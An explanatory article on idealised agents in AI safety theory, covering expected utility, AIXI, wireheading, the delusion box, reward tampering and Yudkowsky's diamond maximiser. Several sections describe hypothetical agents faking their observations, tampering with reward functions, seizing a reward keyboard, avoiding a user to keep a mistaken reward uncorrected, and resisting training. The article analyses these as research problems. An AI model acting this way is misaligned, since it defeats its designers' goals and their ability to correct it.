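# Idealised agents in AI safety thought experiments: world models, and utility functions defined over them

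## What are the parts of the idealised agent?

An idealised agent, in the literature on AI safety, is an imaginary decision-maker with two parts, a model of the world and a utility function that scores the ways the world might be. The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, whose utility function counts paperclips. Another is the diamond maximiser, which researchers use to study how to specify a goal for a machine. Writers use these agents to reason about what a very capable machine would do with a given goal, and whether its designers could give it the goal they intended.

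The division into two parts comes from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view, which not everyone accepts, is that an agent's beliefs and its desires or values together determine what it does. In the idealised agent, the world model represents the beliefs and the utility function represents the desires. Separating them lets a writer change one while holding the other fixed. For example, a paperclip maximiser can learn a great deal of chemistry without any change in its desire for paperclips.

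The agent receives observations, the data from its sensors. From these it infers a world model, an internal account of what exists and how it changes, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. The agent can't directly observe most of what the model contains. For example, it infers the presence of a chair from a camera's pixels. Quantities that it infers but never observes are called latent variables. The model's ontology is the kinds of things and variables that make it up, such as atoms, fields or people. The utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In these thought experiments, the outcomes are usually values of latent variables, such as the amount of diamond or the number of paperclips.

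### The rule for choosing

An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it needs a rule that combines how likely each outcome is with how good it is. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid e, a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action open to the agent, $e$ is the evidence, meaning everything the agent has observed so far, and $o$ is an outcome. $P(o \mid e, a)$ is the probability of $o$, according to the agent's world model, if the agent has seen $e$ and does $a$. $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. The sum over all possible outcomes is the action's expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. "Arg max" picks out $a^{*}$, the action with the highest expected utility.

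The utilities contain more information than a ranking of the outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which action has the highest expected utility. Widening only some of the gaps between utilities can change it, even if the outcomes stay in the same order.

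Decision theorists disagree about whether $U$ has to correspond to anything inside the agent. According to the encyclopedia's companion entry on rivals to expected utility (2022), some hold that a utility function measures something real, such as strength of desire, and others that it is only a convenient way to write down preferences. Representation theorems, which derive a utility function from preferences that obey certain axioms, do not settle the disagreement. Thought experiments in AI safety tend to go further than either view requires by treating the function as a component that a designer could write and install.

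### A diamond in a box

Suppose a closed box may hold a diamond, and the agent's model gives this a probability of 0.3. The agent looks through a crack in the lid. If there is a diamond inside, it sees a glint with probability 0.9. If there is none it may still see one, from a bit of glass perhaps, with probability 0.2. The agent can then move the box to a vault or leave it alone. Moving it is worth 1 if the box holds a diamond and costs 0.5 in any case. Leaving it is worth 0. That makes four possible situations:

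| Diamond | Glint | Probability | Utility of moving | Utility of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.5 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | −0.5 | 0 |
| no | no | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | −0.5 | 0 |

If the agent sees a glint, it strikes out the two rows without one and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule:

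$$P(\text{diamond} \mid \text{glint}) = \frac{0.27}{0.27 + 0.14} \approx 0.66$$

Moving the box now has an expected utility of about 0.66 − 0.5 = 0.16, which is greater than 0, so the agent moves it. If the agent sees no glint, the probability of a diamond falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.56), or about 0.05. Moving the box would then have an expected utility of about −0.45, so the agent leaves it where it is.

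The values in the two utility columns depend on whether the box contains a diamond, not on whether it glints. In the vault, a diamond is worth the same whether or not it glints, and an empty box is worth nothing even if it glints. The glint affects the decision only by changing the probabilities.

The agent nevertheless has a reason to look. Without looking, it would use its original probability of 0.3, calculate that moving the box was worth −0.2, and leave it. If it looks first, it has a 0.41 probability of seeing a glint, in which case it moves the box and gains 0.16 on average, so looking has an expected value of about 0.065. The utility function doesn't need a separate term for curiosity. The size of the utilities matters as well as their order. If moving the box reduced utility by 0.7 instead of 0.5, the outcomes would keep the same order, with a diamond in the vault best and an empty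 box in the vault worst, but the agent would leave the box even after seeing a glint.

### How such an agent might work inside

A table was adequate for two unknowns, but for thirty yes-or-no unknowns it would have more than a billion rows. In *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) complain that most people nonetheless imagine a Bayesian agent working through such a table, listing every possible history of the world, checking each one against each new observation, and averaging utility over all of them. They accept this as a description of how the agent behaves, but doubt that it is a good picture of how the agent works internally.

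Wentworth and Lorell start with a causal diagram, a network in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. The storage it needs grows in proportion to the number of variables, whereas a table of every combination of values doubles in size with each new yes-or-no variable. Thirty yes-or-no variables with at most three direct causes each need at most 240 numbers. The model needs even less storage if it is written like a computer program, as small causal submodels that call one another. Their toy example is a model of the factorial function that calls itself with a smaller number, so a few lines represent an infinite diagram. An agent in a warehouse could similarly keep one submodel of a box and reuse it for every box. A model can therefore represent a world larger than the agent's memory, provided that the world has enough repeated structure.

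Updates are also mostly local, because most observations affect only a few neighbouring parts of the model. Someone who sees a bird fly past the office window learns nothing about the price of petrol. Wentworth and Lorell imagine the submodels passing messages to their neighbours until the changes die away, usually after a short distance. They concede that nobody yet knows exactly what algorithm would do this in a large and complicated model.

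Latent variables help keep the messages short, because one latent can account for many correlations. Early twentieth-century biologists noticed that certain species shared many traits, and inferred a common ancestry that they had not observed. A model that includes this ancestry doesn't need to link every trait to every other. But two agents can make identical predictions without using the same latents. One might explain a run of die rolls by an unknown bias in the die, while the other might treat the rolls as correlated in complicated ways.

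Wentworth and Lorell point out that an agent never has to work out the full expected utility of each action, although the formula seems to require it. The agent needs only the difference between the options, which it can usually compute without consulting most of its model. Someone choosing between two lunches may care about a relative's collection of old milk bottles, but the choice won't affect the bottles, so they cancel out of the comparison. The philosopher Mark Colyvan has proposed comparing acts by such differences for another reason, according to the encyclopedia's entry on rivals. Some gambles with infinitely many possible payoffs have no expected utility, because adding up the terms in a different order gives a different total. If a second gamble pays a dollar more than one of these in every case, it is plainly better, and subtracting case by case shows this even though the ordinary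 formula can't rank the two.

The last element is a cache, which stores values the agent has already worked out so that it can reuse them. The agent with the box might store 0.065 as the value of looking into boxes. If the cost of a move then rose to 0.7, a look could no longer change what the agent did, so it would be worth nothing. Until the agent updated its cache, it would still give up as much as 0.065 for a look. Its stored values would contradict both its utility function and its beliefs about costs. The agent can catch such errors with a local check, comparing the stored value of a situation with the values of the situations that can follow from it to see whether they satisfy the Bellman equation. An agent with a stale cache does not behave as the formula requires, and Wentworth and Lorell include the cache so that a broadly Bayesian picture can cover some of the inconsistency that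 people show.

### A model that matches nothing

An agent can meet all these requirements even if its model is false. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid. In their example, an agent models itself as living inside the Game of Life, and its utility function counts gliders, but its input comes from a light sensor in an office and its output goes to a motor there. Its predictions will often be wrong and it will do nothing of interest, yet Wentworth and Lorell count it as a perfectly valid Bayesian agent because it updates its beliefs by the right rule and picks the action with the highest expected number of gliders.

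The agent's wiring determines what its observations and actions correspond to in the office, but its latent variables don't correspond to anything there. Bayes' rule can't fix this, because it only moves probability among the hypotheses the agent started with, and all of them are Games of Life. The glider count is an ontology-relative utility function, meaning that its inputs are items in one particular world model, so it is undefined in a model without gliders. The diamond in the box raises the same problem. The formula uses a variable labelled "diamond" and the numbers 0.3 and 0.9, but nothing in the arithmetic connects the label to a crystal of carbon. Wentworth and Lorell think that most latent variables in most human minds do correspond to things in the world, but they regard this as an empirical fact that needs explaining.

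### Outside the world, with unlimited computing power

The agent with the box has one input, a glint, and one output, a decision to move or leave the box. Nothing in the box can overheat the agent's processor or alter its table of probabilities. The assumption that agent and environment are separate except for an input and an output channel is called the Cartesian boundary, a name that recalls Descartes's division between mind and matter. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain it with Alexei, a character playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and touches only the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the presses that score best. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. An embedded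 agent, by contrast, is a physical part of the world it models and smaller than that world. For such agents the assumption fails in ways that Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have begun to state mathematically.

An unbounded agent is one defined as having unlimited computing power. The main example in Eliezer Yudkowsky's page *Unbounded analysis* is a chess program that Claude Shannon described in 1950, which would play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal moves. No physical computer could finish the search, and it took another 47 years for Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov using a method that needed less computation, but Shannon's outline had already made clear what the task involved. The page also describes a looser use of "unbounded", for agents that know their environment perfectly or can simulate all of it. The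 two uses differ because an agent may have unlimited computing power and still not know which world it is in.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an agent of that sort and is also Cartesian. It avoids the Game of Life agent's problem by starting with a far wider range of hypotheses. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI tries to maximise its total reward over its lifetime. Its hypotheses about the environment are all the computer programs that could be producing what it receives.

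Shorter programs start with more weight. A program $\ell$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. This is a numerical form of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives another reason to favour shorter explanations. There are $2^N$ possible explanations $N$ bits long, so each one must get a smaller share of the weight as $N$ grows.

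AIXI learns by eliminating programs that don't reproduce what it has observed. Suppose it has received the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. A short program that alternates for ever remains, and so does a longer one that alternates for six steps and then prints only ones. AIXI gives the shorter program more weight, so it considers 0 more likely as the next digit. To choose an action, it runs all the remaining programs forward under every course of action it might take and averages the total reward by the programs' weights. This calculation accounts for its being able to choose again at each later step with more information. It then takes the first step of the best plan, observes the result and repeats the process.

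AIXI's world model is the weighted mixture of surviving programs. Hutter remarks that any ontology it has is implicit in those programs, none of which has a part labelled "diamond". In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain that AIXI is the best possible agent in the sense that no other agent can expect more reward on average over all computable environments, with these weights, although another may do better in a particular environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it, however large. Its hypotheses are all computable, so AIXI is not among them.

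AIXI also lacks a utility function like the one in the box example. It receives its reward as part of its perceptual input, so it maximises that number rather than a latent variable that it infers. If AIXI were rewarded for glints, it would pursue glints whether or not there was a diamond behind them.

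## Does the agent care about what it observes or about what its model says is there?

The agent with the box valued a diamond that it couldn't see, whereas AIXI values a number that arrives through its sensors. A designer could also take an intermediate approach and score the whole stream of sensor readings. The choice matters because a capable agent may be able to interfere with its own sensors, and only some agents would gain from doing so. Researchers often call this interference wireheading, after experiments in which rats could stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains and neglected to eat.

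An agent that maximises reward gives an action $a$ the value

$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid e, a)\, r$$

where $e$ is again everything the agent has observed so far and $r$ is the reward it might receive. It needs its world model only to forecast this number. An agent that values observations uses

$$V_{\text{obs}}(a) = \sum_{x} P(x \mid e, a)\, U(x)$$

where $x$ is a possible stream of sensor readings. Its model has to forecast the readings, but any latent variables will do if they forecast well, because $U$ doesn't depend on them. An agent that values the modelled state of the world uses

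$$V_{\text{state}}(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid e, a)\, U(s)$$

where $s$ is a state of the world as the model represents it. This agent's model must include a variable for the thing the designer wants, and the designer must be able to find that variable in order to write $U$. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, consider this a serious drawback, since the designers of a neural network may not understand how it represents the world. Reward is much easier to use. A person can hand it out when satisfied, without knowing anything about the agent's model.

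### Building a diamond or photographing one

Suppose a robot has a camera pointed at its workbench and can take one of two actions. "Build" makes a diamond with probability 0.8, and the camera shows the diamond if the robot makes one. "Cover" makes no diamond but puts a photograph of one in front of the camera, so the camera always shows a diamond. One version of the robot gets utility 1 if the camera shows a diamond, and another gets utility 1 if, according to its model, there is a diamond on the bench.

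| Action | Utility over observations | Utility over the modelled world |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cover | 1 | 0 |

Suppose two robots have the same beliefs, but one values its observations and the other values the state of the world as its model describes it. The first covers its camera with a photograph of a diamond, while the second builds a diamond. The first robot knows that there is no diamond behind the photograph, but its utility function depends only on what the camera shows.

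A robot that maximises reward also covers the camera if its reward comes from a program that checks the picture. If people decide the reward, its choice depends on what it believes they are rewarding. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent with two hypotheses. Its reward might be whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard, or it might be a measure of how satisfied its operators are. As long as the operators enter honest numbers, both hypotheses fit the evidence. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which one is true.

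One possible remedy for the robot that values observations is to make its utility depend on its actions as well as its sensor readings. A picture of a diamond could be worth 1 after "Build" and 0 after "Cover", and the robot would then build. Daniel Dewey proposed agents of this general type in 2011 and called them observation-utility maximisers. They apply a utility function to their own history of interaction with the world instead of receiving a score from outside. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a suitable function of the history exists whenever some fixed policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, reliably does the task. The function can assign high utility for as long as the agent follows that policy. But they point out that a designer who knew the policy could program it directly. A designer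 who didn't know it would have to anticipate every kind of photograph, screen and painted lens that could fool the sensors.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, replace the photograph with a device that can show the agent anything. Every observation from the environment passes through this "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box to run on the next observation. At first the box passes observations on unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that learn and plan in the same way as AIXI but have different utility functions. They assume that each agent has explored enough to become confident that the box exists, and ask which of them would use it.

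| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest observation | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Seeing, as soon as possible, observations that meet a goal | Yes, to produce those observations quickly |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
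| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can | Not consistently, because the box hides what it could learn |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$, because it brings a reward of 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar{r} + (1 - p)$. The agent will therefore use the box whenever $p$ is greater than $1/(2 - \bar{r})$, and may use it at lower values of $p$. This threshold is about 0.83 if honest work brings an average reward of 0.8, and about 0.67 if it brings 0.5.

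The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence that the box exists, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If the box could produce the right observations in 3 steps and reaching the goal without it would take 10, the agent would use the box even if it thought the box had only a 1 in 100 chance of existing.

The reinforcement-learning agent can falsify its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, so it can still see what is happening around it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace the observations themselves, so they lose sight of their surroundings. This difference matters when Ring and Orseau drop the assumption that the agent is indestructible and let the environment rewrite its code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its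 code unchanged, because it permanently receives maximum reward unless its code is changed. An agent that has deceived its sensors might therefore still act forcefully in the world to protect itself.

Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as proved theorems. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, though such an agent would be little help to someone who wanted diamonds. None of the four agents values the state of the world according to its model, so the comparison doesn't show whether an agent that did would use the box.

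### Hibbard's model-based utility

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, argues that it would not. His agent works in two steps. It learns a model of the environment from its history, and then computes utility from the variables in that model:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here $h$ is the history of actions and observations, $q$ is the model the agent has learned from it, and $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal variables. For the robot, $z$ would include whether there is a diamond on the bench. The probability of a diamond and the utility are both 1 if the robot builds a diamond and then sees it, and both 0 if it covers the camera and sees the same picture. The utility is still a function of the history, as in Dewey's agents, but the designer doesn't have to list the tricks that shouldn't count, because the model accounts for their effects.

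Hibbard arrived at the idea by considering his own motives. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared whether they were happy. He would therefore try to avoid any delusion that kept him from knowing how they were.

He tests the idea on two toy environments. In the simpler one, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then resets at random. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly guesses the switch's next position, and it can overwrite its own view of the switch. If it watches the switch, it is certain of the answer on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The agent therefore leaves its view alone, because if it kept overwriting it, it would have to guess every time and would average only 0.5.

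The agent protects its sensors in this example because it needs information to act well. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears if the environment is deterministic and the agent has already learned to predict it perfectly. Such an agent would gain nothing from accurate observations or from deceiving itself. He also acknowledges that he has given examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents.

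### Judging the future by the current utility function

An agent that leaves its sensors alone might still change its utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can type a certain command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on which function it uses to evaluate the future. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with the function it will have by then, so it types the command. A "realistic" agent uses its current function, and it doesn't type the command because it predicts that it would then stop trying to win at chess. The paper proves that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only harmless changes to itself. This result requires the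 agent to foresee how changing its utility function would alter its behaviour. An "ignorant" agent also uses its current function but lacks this foresight, so it is indifferent to the command and might type it by accident.

In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues apply the same principle to reinforcement learning and call it current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. They credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary agent at time $k$ tries to maximise the first of these sums, and a current-RF agent the second:

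$$\sum_{t>k} R(s_t; \theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(s_t; \theta_k)$$

The reward function has settings $\theta_t$ at time $t$. The ordinary agent can raise its total reward by changing future settings. The current-RF agent simulates the future states $s_t$ and scores them with the reward function's current settings.

In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The designers want diamonds but have mistakenly set the reward function to reward rocks. A user will correct the reward function if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change the settings itself by standing on certain squares. The ordinary agent changes the settings so that both objects are rewarded, then collects everything. A current-RF agent that plans for changes in its own later behaviour preserves the mistake by avoiding the user, and keeps collecting rocks. A current-RF agent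 that plans as if it would always follow its current settings neither avoids the user nor alters the settings, and it collects diamonds once the user has corrected the reward function.

None of this stops the agent from tampering with its camera. If the current function gives 1 to a picture of a diamond, "Cover" is still worth 1 and "Build" 0.8. The 2016 paper notes that its theorem likewise doesn't stop the chess program from rigging the board display. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its lens. To deal with this, Everitt and colleagues use a modified form of Hibbard's proposal, calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation.

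### When does model-based utility protect the sensors?

Defining utility over the model helps only if utility depends on the right part of the model. The robot's model includes its camera, so "the camera shows a diamond" is also a fact about the modelled world. A robot that valued this fact would cover the camera. Everitt and Hutter prove that the incentive to tamper disappears if utility does not depend on the condition of the sensors. They also give an example of a state-based utility function that does depend on it and therefore rewards tampering.

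The designer also needs to write a utility function that picks out the right variable in a model the agent has not yet learned. Hibbard suggests writing a specification, such as a description or a set of images, for the agent to match to something in the model. He accepts that it may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or goes on searching. If the utility function misreads some of the agent's beliefs, the agent can seek out those beliefs. The model may also never acquire the variable. Everitt and colleagues point out that when a model is trained to predict observations, keeping track of the task improves its predictions only if some possible future observation would reveal how the task was going. If no observation could ever distinguish a real diamond from the photograph, representing the difference would not improve the predictions of the robot's model.

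Even if the utility function is defined over the right variable, the model has to be accurate. Suppose the robot learned its model while the camera was always uncovered, and concluded that whatever appears in the picture is on the bench. If it assigned a 0.9 probability that the photograph would produce a real diamond, it would prefer "Cover" to "Build" without intending to deceive itself. Hibbard regards this as a separate and more basic kind of failure. His page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that a learned model is always an approximation, because the agent's experience and computing resources are limited.

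Another difficulty arises if the agent is still learning what its utility function should be. Dewey also proposed agents of this sort. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* explains that they weigh each possible future by its probability and score it with the utility functions that would seem likely if that future came about. This can give an agent a reason to manufacture evidence. Everitt and Hutter describe a chess program that gives a 2/3 probability to losing being worth −1 and a 1/3 probability to its being worth 1. The expected value of a loss is then −1/3, so the program prefers a neutral position, worth 0. But it learns about its utility function from reward. If it loses and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, the evidence will indicate that losing is worth 1, so the expected value of this plan is 1.

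Everitt and Hutter's solution allows only actions after which the rewards the agent expects to see match those implied by its current beliefs about utility. In a small simulation, an ordinary reward agent always chose a rigged sensor. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an unrigged sensor.

### If the agent can change its model

Suppose the robot has a third action, "Edit", which alters its world model so that the robot becomes certain there is a diamond on the bench, but makes no diamond. If the robot scores the future by what it will believe at that time, "Edit" is worth 1 and beats "Build". If it scores the future with its present model, "Edit" is worth 0. Model-based utility therefore removes the incentive to corrupt the model only if the agent evaluates its plans with its present model.

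Using the present model can also make the agent reluctant to make useful changes to it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of two models that store the same belief in different orders, one as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number would encourage opposite behaviour if the agent switched models. An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its model. Because further training changes the model, the agent could also have a reason to resist training. An agent that plans as if it would always use its present model has no such reason. Both results assume that the model affects the outside world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the model and respond to it, the agent might want to alter it to influence their response.

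These results cover only the agent's own incentives. They don't protect against a hardware fault, an attacker or a photograph that someone else puts over the lens, any of which might lead the robot to pursue diamonds that it wrongly believes are there.

### AIXI with other utility functions

AIXI's Cartesian boundary prevents it from corrupting its own model, but it could still gain by tampering with its reward. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still presented AIXI as a reward maximiser whose hypotheses include every computable reward function.

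Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the total reward with a much wider class of utility functions. Their agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$V^{\pi} = \int u(h)\, dP^{\pi}(h)$$

where $h$ is a whole history of actions and observations, which may be infinite. The integral is an average over histories, weighted by the probabilities that AIXI's mixture of hypotheses gives them under that policy. Earlier writers had suggested particular alternatives to reward, but Wyeth and Hutter believe they are the first to define a general class rigorously and show that a best policy exists. Part of their motivation is AI alignment, for which a utility function that users can specify may be desirable.

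The function $u$ must be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future can change its value only slightly. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

The generalisation also raises the question of how to interpret hypotheses that stop making predictions. Some programs in AIXI's mixture produce output for a while and then stop, and no algorithm can weed them all out, so the probabilities of the next observation can add up to less than 1. The missing probability can be interpreted as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter propose that it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next, and they study an agent that assumes the worst possible continuation.

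The interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward is given. The reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3 if the end of the interaction means death. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, since that is the lowest reward available, and the risky policy is worth 4/3. The two interpretations would agree if the lowest possible reward were 0. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, but they say that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

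This version of AIXI has a utility function over histories, so it is closer to Dewey's agents than to Hibbard's. The function could assign 1 to a picture of a diamond after "Build" and 0 to the same picture after "Cover". To make the agent value diamonds in general, a designer would have to work out which possible histories involve real diamonds, or identify what represents diamonds in the programs that make up its world model.

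## Why is it hard to specify an agent that makes diamonds?

Under Hibbard's proposal, the designer must find the right variable in a model the agent has not yet learned. Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this job into a research problem in *Diamond maximizer*, one of his pages about AI alignment on the website Arbital. The task is to describe a program that would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The program can require a computer far too large to build, as long as it is finite.

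### An exact goal

Human values are complicated and nobody can state them fully, so Yudkowsky chose diamond, which seems to have an exact physical definition. He counts carbon atoms that are covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any atom with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend with four such bonds, measured along each atom's own path through spacetime. A million of these atoms that last ten years therefore count as much as ten million that last one year.

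According to Yudkowsky, any exact definition of diamond would do, as long as nothing other than diamond scored best on it. One such definition counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Neopentane, a gas at room temperature, has one such atom at the centre of each molecule. The molecule's other four carbon atoms don't count, whereas nearly every atom in a large diamond does, so an agent with a fixed supply of carbon would still score higher by making diamond.

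If nobody can describe a diamond maximiser even with an exact goal and unlimited computing power, then giving a machine a goal must be hard for some reason besides the complexity of human values or a shortage of computing power. Yudkowsky also describes an "unreflective" version that removes most of the remaining difficulties. It runs on a Cartesian computer, which nothing in the environment can damage or alter, and never has to deal with agents that can predict its decisions.

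| Difficulty | Diamond maximiser | Unreflective version |
|---|---|---|
| Stating complicated human values | Removed | Removed |
| Something unintended scoring best | Removed, if the definition is sound | Removed, if the definition is sound |
| Understanding that damage to its computer would stop it | Remains | Removed |
| Keeping its goal when it changes itself or builds other agents | Remains | Largely removed |
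| Dealing with agents that can predict its decisions | Remains | Removed |
| Reasoning about mathematical facts it hasn't worked out | Remains | Removed |
| Making its goal refer to diamonds in its world model | Remains | Remains |

Yudkowsky thinks the problem in the last row, ontology identification, is plausibly the main difficulty left in the unreflective version. This means making a goal refer to the intended things in a world model whose form is not known in advance.

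### What the programmer doesn't know

Yudkowsky's *Ontology identification problem*, on Arbital, describes two gaps in the programmer's knowledge. One, the unknown substrate, is that the programmer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. Carbon nuclei contain protons, and protons contain quarks, but quarks may consist of something that nobody has discovered. Physicists have described the world in terms of quantum fields for less than a century.

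The other gap is that the programmer doesn't know how the agent represents diamonds. A programmer might know exactly what diamonds are and still be unable to find them in the agent's model, because the agent's memory would look like a mass of ones and zeros. The programmer could show the agent some diamonds and note which parts of the memory changed, but the agent might later reorganise its memory to run faster, and those parts might then no longer represent diamonds.

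An agent's world model might be unreadable even to a programmer with a complete theory of physics, which Yudkowsky illustrates with AIXI. He uses a modified AIXI to illustrate how a fully readable model might still rest on false physics.

### Looking for diamonds in AIXI's programs

AIXI-tl is a finite variant of AIXI whose hypotheses are the programs shorter than $l$ bits that run in less than time $t$. Even if $l$ is only 100, there are more than $10^{30}$ candidates, so no programmer could inspect and label them one by one. The programmer needs a general rule that takes any program and returns the number of diamonds there would be after a given action.

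Yudkowsky argues that nobody has a rule for counting the diamonds in an AIXI-tl world model, because the design fixes the meaning of only a program's input and output. The input is the agent's actions, and the output is a prediction of what the agent will sense, such as the bits that a webcam will send. Everything else in the program can take any form. Three programs might all predict a picture of a diamond on a workbench. One stores the position of every atom. Another stores the same information in a compressed form, in which no single number represents an atom. The third stores a list of pictures to show in turn and has no model of the workbench. A rule based only on the outputs would count pictures instead of diamonds, so the rule would have to use the program's internals, which would take a different method for each format.

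In a more extreme example, a program makes good predictions by simulating a large universe. A superintelligent civilisation evolves there, and the program gives it a motive to predict AIXI's observations. A rule for counting diamonds would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, interpret its thoughts and look for a concept like diamond. Even then, the rule would work only if the civilisation had already estimated how many diamonds there were around AIXI.

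Wyeth and Hutter's generalised AIXI doesn't avoid the difficulty, because its utility functions still score only histories of actions and observations. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't prove the task is impossible, because his examples concern arbitrary programs, and a particular learning method might produce only programs that people can read.

### AIXI-atomic

A programmer could therefore restrict the agent to hypotheses the programmer can read. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who know about atoms but have not discovered nuclei or quantum mechanics, roughly as in 1900. They build AIXI-atomic, an agent whose only hypotheses are simulations of universes made of classical atoms, all written in one standard format. In this format, the number 6 marks a carbon atom, and each atom is followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the carbon atoms whose lists contain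 exactly four other carbon atoms.

Classical physics conflicts with ordinary observations. For example, it predicts that a hot object should give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. Yudkowsky therefore lets the programmers add special rules that reproduce everything they have seen so far. A list of atoms also doesn't specify where the agent is or how the atoms produce its sensor readings, so he supposes that every simulated universe contains a single computer of the kind that runs AIXI-atomic, and that the agent has a simple function for turning simulated light on its webcam into webcam data. These last two assumptions avoid most of the problem of naturalised induction, which is how an agent that belongs to the world should work out its place in it.

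AIXI-atomic learns and plans like AIXI, but it scores each simulated future by how much diamond it contains, up to some time limit, instead of by reward.

Eventually AIXI-atomic sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. It can't conclude that carbon atoms have parts, as a person would, because atoms are the smallest things in all its hypotheses. It can only look for a universe of classical atoms that would produce the same readings. Yudkowsky expects the best such universe to contain an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to AIXI-atomic's webcam.

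This absurd-sounding hypothesis would have an advantage if simpler universes start with more weight, as in AIXI. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe a universe with a separate exception for each of a million surprising readings. Describing a universe with the giant computer only requires describing the computer and quantum physics. If that takes 100,000 bits in total, the second universe starts with $2^{900{,}000}$ times the weight of the first.

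AIXI-atomic would now regard its surroundings as a simulation. If it made a diamond in the laboratory, the state of the giant computer in its model would change, but no object of type 6 would gain four neighbours of type 6, so the diamond would be worth nothing to it. It would try to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe, where it believes the computer is. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what it would actually do.

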